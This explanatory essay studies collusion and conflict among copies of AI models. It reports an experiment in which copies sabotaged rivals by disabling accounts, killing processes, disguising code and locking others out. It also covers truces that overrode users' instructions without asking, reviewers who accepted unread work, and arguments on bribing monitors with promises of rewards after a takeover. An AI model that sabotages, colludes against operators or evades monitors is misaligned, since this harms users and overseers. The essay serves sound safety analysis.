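Identical weights could produce goals that refer to the copy itself or goals that refer to the world. Ten copies that each have the goal "my task should pass" pursue ten different outcomes, whereas ten copies with the goal "the website should stay online" all pursue the same one.

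Suppose two copies are rewriting the same program, one in Rust and the other in Go, and only one version can be deployed. If both continue, they wreck each other's work and each loses a point. In the first table, a copy scores 1 only if its own version is deployed.

| "My version should go live" | Copy 2 continues | Copy 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 continues** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **Copy 1 stops** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

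In the second table, both copies want a working program and don't care about the language.

| "The program should work" | Copy 2 continues | Copy 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 continues** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy 1 stops** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the shared goal, the copies only need to break symmetry. If they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, their best strategy is for each to continue with probability one third, which earns a third of a point on average. If copy 1 can send one bit meaning "I'll continue", the average rises to a full point.

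With the separate goals, the same bit is much less useful, because each copy wants the other to believe that it will continue. They could instead toss a coin that both can see, which would earn each of them half a point on average. In this simple game, the loser of the toss has no reason to break the deal, since continuing would only start a fight. On a real computer, the loser might be able to lock the winner out, so the winner would have to spend time guarding its work.

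Even when each copy's goal is about itself, the goals don't always conflict. Two copies with unrelated programs can both succeed, and the same means may help copies with different tasks. In July 2026, for example, one reliable way to fool the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task.

### Three copies, three languages

Anthropic tested what copies of a model do when they can't all complete their tasks. It gave three copies separate computers and told each to rewrite the same Python program, which was on a fourth computer, in another language. Each copy had a different target language and didn't know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, watching the copies for four hours each time.

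All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone.

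Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

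Shared weights didn't give these copies a shared end, since a few words of difference in their prompts were enough to make them work against each other, at least for a while. Bandwidth wasn't the obstacle to cooperation, because naming one of three languages takes less than two bits and the agents could leave notes on the computer they were fighting over. In the runs that ended well, they often used files or the messages attached to code changes to apologise and explain their instructions.

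Despite the 98% figure, in some runs one copy of Mythos 5 locked the others out first, then reversed the lockout and settled the conflict. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to settle such conflicts doesn't simply rise with its other abilities, and that more capable models can resort to force more quickly.

Not every truce is good for the operator. In many, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, which is probably what most operators would want. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had assigned. The agents made peace by overriding two of their three instructions without asking anyone, which was collusion if the users would have objected.

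### Do agents adopt the goals they are given?

An operator can also try to give agents a common goal, but they may not act on it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put agents in a game where each needed information that others held and lost nothing by sharing its own. Their instructions were to maximise the group's success, but some of the eight models still withheld useful information.

The opposite failure appears when agents are supposed to check each other. In each of ten episodes in *PROVE* (2026), two agents complete a task and then review each other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after reading its complete log. But a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Over time, both drift into accepting work they haven't read.

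The narrow channel encouraged the collusion here because the agents had enough bandwidth to exchange verdicts but not enough to check whether those verdicts were justified. An operator who restricts messages between a worker and its reviewer may need to give the reviewer the evidence another way.

### Can designers set AI systems against each other?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes building this kind of conflict into how an organisation works. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems check budgets and results and report to humans.

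Collusion among AI systems is fragile because any one critic could expose a bad plan. Each system communicates only with the few others it needs, which limits the channels for arranging collusion. A system that doesn't remember earlier questions can't return a favour. Developers can also train the systems on different information, so some systems may not understand the situation well enough to notice an opportunity to collude.

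Drexler claims that designers *can* build groups in which collusion fails, so one example of a group that colludes doesn't refute him. But filling every role in such a group with copies of one model would remove much of the protection. Even with different instructions, as in Anthropic's experiment, the copies would share blind spots, so five critics running on the same weights would be closer to one source of information than to five.

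The standard reply is that capable systems with different goals can still bargain. If twenty systems would all do better by cooperating against their operators, each has a reason to look for a way to do so, and the operators have to block every way the systems might find. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) doesn't fully accept this worry, but he illustrates it in *On heterogeneous objectives* with a game about stealing cookies.

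Every day, two agents can each try to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. Since interfering with a theft always brings an immediate gain, it may seem that no theft will ever succeed.

That changes if the agents meet repeatedly, for the same reason that repetition helps rival sellers keep prices high. If both steal and neither interferes, each earns 1 point a day. An agent that breaks this arrangement earns 2 points once, and then nothing if neither risks stealing afterwards, so keeping it is at least as good if the chance of another day is at least 50%.

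Agents that meet only once could still collude if they could make binding promises, read each other's reasoning or simulate each other. Christiano compares relying on their inability to do these things to building a machine that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to reach it. Someone still has to rule out every other way the machine could get the cookie.

He doubts that collusion is inevitable because of how training works. The usual method adjusts a model to do better in the situations it meets, and doesn't reward it for changing which situations arise. If interfering scores higher now, training favours interfering, even when tolerance would have made later situations easier. On this view, the agents that steal cookies together come from a different, more open-ended kind of optimisation.

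This argument is strongest for systems trained on one decision at a time. An agent rewarded at the end of a long task could learn in training that early tolerance brings more reward later. An agent with a memory might learn this while working, much as the reviewers in *PROVE* did.

### Would one copy report another?

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a newer argument that copies of one model may not be allies. It concerns "fitness-seeking" models, which mainly aim to do well in training and evaluations. A common kind aims for a high reward on its current task. Two copies of this kind have separate goals, as in the first payoff table, and one would report the other if that raised its own reward.

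If each copy cares only about its own reward, one copy could be a useful monitor for another. The monitor would have no obvious reason to hide the other copy's misconduct, because doing so would risk its own reward and gain it nothing. If both copies instead wanted the same long-term change in the world, a reward for reporting would matter to the monitor only if it helped bring about that change.

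Redwood Research also describes several ways this protection could fail:

- A monitor might approve a harmful action because it expects the approval to earn a higher reward.
- Some copies may want the model to stay in use. Exposing another copy could lead the developer to withdraw the model, so they would have a common interest in silence.
- One copy might develop an ambitious goal during a long task and spread it through shared memory or messages. This would need to happen only once.
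- An ambitious copy could promise to reward the others after a takeover. If a takeover looked likely, they might believe it, because the rewards would cost so little.

The last two depend partly on communication, so Redwood Research recommends limiting channels that people can't read. The essay describes its analysis as speculative, and nobody has shown that a current model's motives are this simple. The agents of July 2026 only partly fit the description. Their obsession with the grader looks like fitness-seeking, but a purely selfish copy wouldn't have given up its task for other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run. It agreed, reasoning that it already had almost no chance of success.

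Copies with conflicting instructions work against each other, but the newest models are becoming good at ending these conflicts. If an operator relies on rivalry between copies, the copies may therefore negotiate an end to it.

### What makes a dissenter reliable?

A copy is a reliable dissenter if it would expose a scheme even when the other copies want it to stay quiet. Prompting a copy to report misconduct helps only if the copy has access to the evidence. It also needs a way to reach a human, which the agents in July apparently lacked.

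A dissenter's reason for reporting should still hold after it talks with the group. Rewarding true reports may work on a copy that cares about its own reward and trusts the offer. Redwood Research warns that if developers break such promises, AI systems may find out over time. A copy that objects to the scheme might be harder to bribe, but an argument that persuades one copy could persuade many. Using a different model as the dissenter reduces that risk, as does keeping the dissenter out of the group's discussions.

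The people or systems that receive a report also have to take it seriously. Anthropic points out that courts protect a lone witness and peer review gives weight to a dissenting reviewer, while groups of agents have no such institutions yet. If a dissenter has an 80% chance of noticing a scheme and a 90% chance of reporting it once it notices, and the operator acts on half of such reports, its report would stop the scheme only 36% of the time.

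### Plans that need secrecy and plans that need numbers

How much damage a dissenter does depends on what the plan requires. The table assumes a group of 1,200 copies.

| What the plan needs | Dissenters needed to stop it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1, if the operator believes its report and acts in time |
| All 1,200 copies | 1, by refusing to take part |
| At least 700 copies | 501, by refusing |
| Any single copy | All 1,200, by refusing |

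The attack on Hugging Face depended on having enough willing agents, and the agents made little effort to hide it from people. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it entirely. It didn't tell any human, so its refusal only removed one participant out of about 700.

A plan that needs both secrecy and many participants is much more vulnerable to exposure. Suppose an operator has made 12 of the 1,200 copies reliable dissenters, and the plotters can't tell which. If they recruit 10 copies at random, they have a 90% chance of missing all 12. With 100 recruits the chance falls to 35%, and with 700 it falls to about 1 in 40,000.

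Those figures apply to plots in which the plotters have to approach their recruits. If the copies act alike because of their training, as when each grades the others' work leniently, no copy has to recruit another. A dissenter might then see only its own small part of the pattern and have no plot to report.
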